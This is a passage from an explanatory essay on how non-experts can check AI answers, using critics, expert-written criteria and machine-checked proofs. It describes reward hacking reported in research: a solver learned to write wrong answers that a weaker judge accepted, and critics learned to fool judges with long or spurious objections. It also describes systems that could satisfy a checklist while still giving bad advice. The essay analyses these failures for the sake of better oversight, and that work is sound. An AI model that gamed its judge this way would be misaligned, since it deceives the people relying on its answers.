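This matters more for novices. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and a critic objects to eight of the ten wrong answers but also to 18 of the right ones. An expert can examine the 26 objections and keep the eight that are sound. A novice who believes every objection will reject 18 right answers along with the eight wrong ones. If she ignores them all, she will accept all ten wrong answers. To do better, she has to tell sound objections from unsound ones, which is the problem she started with, though an objection may at least be shorter and more specific than the answer.

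The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested approved wrong answers more often than they invented faults, but they had not been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model judged whether each solution was right. The solver received a higher reward when the judge accepted its answer, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected it.

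At first the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. The judge's accuracy then stayed about the same during training. Without a critic, it fell as the solver learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. The solver's accuracy reached 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained it on the correct answers.

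This is good evidence that a critic can slow the drift towards hidden faults that selection otherwise produces. But the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so it was not a novice. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will usually learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them, but acknowledge that a word limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle fault properly. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

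### Criteria written by experts

Experts can write criteria for others to apply, rather than examining every answer themselves. This could help novices notice missing evidence, which they find especially hard. A cardiologist might write, "Does the answer include a question about whether the patient has had a recent bleed?" Mr Lee's daughter could then identify an answer that leaves this question out, even if she would never have thought of it herself.

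In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) developed criteria of this kind for answers about the news. They interviewed senior specialists about real AI answers, asking what they had noticed and what would have changed their minds. They turned the specialists' reasoning into written rules and had other experts apply the rules to a set of answers. They then adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced those experts' verdicts.

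One set of rules covers the sources an answer cites. The judge puts each source into one of six categories, such as scholarly or commercial, and notes whether a government controls it. The Russian broadcaster RT counts as state-controlled, but the BBC does not, because it is publicly funded and editorially independent. Another set covers political neutrality. For example, an answer may argue for one side if the user asked for that, but an answer to an open question about what a government should do must present more than one view.

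Two experts who had not helped write the rules agreed fairly well when they applied them. Their agreement was 0.83 for types of source, 0.69 for state control and 0.72 for neutrality, on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge also matched the experts' final verdicts closely.

Goldfarb and colleagues then asked two AI coding agents to devise their own ways of rating sources, without the experts' rules. Agreement with the experts about which sources were bad was 0.79 for the judge with expert rules, 0.30 for one agent and 0.03 for the other. The comparison was biased towards the expert rules, because the experts' definition of a bad source included categories that the agents had never seen, and the researchers had repeatedly adjusted their own judge to match expert verdicts. The result shows that models don't reproduce these experts' standards unaided,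 but not that the standards are better. Even the judge with expert rules agreed only weakly with the experts about which whole answers had good sources, with a correlation of 0.37. All five researchers are affiliated with Forum AI, the organisation that developed the method.

More importantly for novices, only experts and an AI judge applied the rules. Some rules would be easy for anyone to use, particularly with a list of state-controlled outlets to consult, but others require judgment. Under one neutrality rule, an answer shouldn't treat a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals, and a rater has to know the subject to tell which is which. Goldfarb and colleagues have not yet reported results for their third set of rules, on factual accuracy, where missing knowledge would matter most.

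Criteria can also cover only the faults their authors foresaw. An answer that includes a question about bleeding but overlooks the patient's failing kidneys will pass a checklist that doesn't mention kidneys. A system trained on the checklist could learn to satisfy every item and still give bad advice. A judge can also have good criteria and fail to apply them. For example, automated judges gave full marks to the wrong diagnosis of a baby's blocked intestine, even though they had been given the correct one.

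### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can do the checking. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is or how convincing it sounds, so a reader doesn't have to judge whether the author is reliable or be able to follow the argument. An obfuscated proof would fail at the faulty step, even if nobody knew beforehand where that was.

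Somebody still has to know that the formal theorem matches the claim people meant to prove. Zhang and colleagues mention that the two may differ in a system that translates informal proofs into formal ones. For example, if the theorem in Lean is that n is a multiple of 3 whenever n² is, Lean will reject the student's argument at line 2. But if someone enters the converse by mistake, Lean will accept a proof of it, and a reader who checks only that Lean accepted the proof will think the original theorem has been proved.

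Such a mistake would be harder to see in a formal version of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones. Mathematicians usually state it as a claim about polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. Roughly, if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies appreciably, then at least one input must have a substantial influence on it. If the formal statement defined "substantial" so loosely that the influence could shrink exponentially as the degree rose, a proof checked in Lean would establish only a much weaker result that mathematicians already knew. A reader also has to know the separate argument that connects these polynomials to quantum computers.

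Checking a statement and its definitions is far less work than checking a whole proof, and a few specialists can do it for everyone else. A person who knows no mathematics then has to trust only those specialists and the proof assistant. Of these methods, this one probably comes closest to making up for a judge's missing knowledge.

Proof assistants work so well in mathematics because mathematicians agree on their axioms. A proof assistant can show that an argument is valid, but not that its premises about the world are true. Someone could write in Lean, a proof assistant, that anticoagulants restore a normal heartbeat, that Mr Lee needs a drug that does so, and that he should therefore take an anticoagulant. Lean would accept the inference, but his daughter would still need a cardiologist to tell her that the first premise is false.
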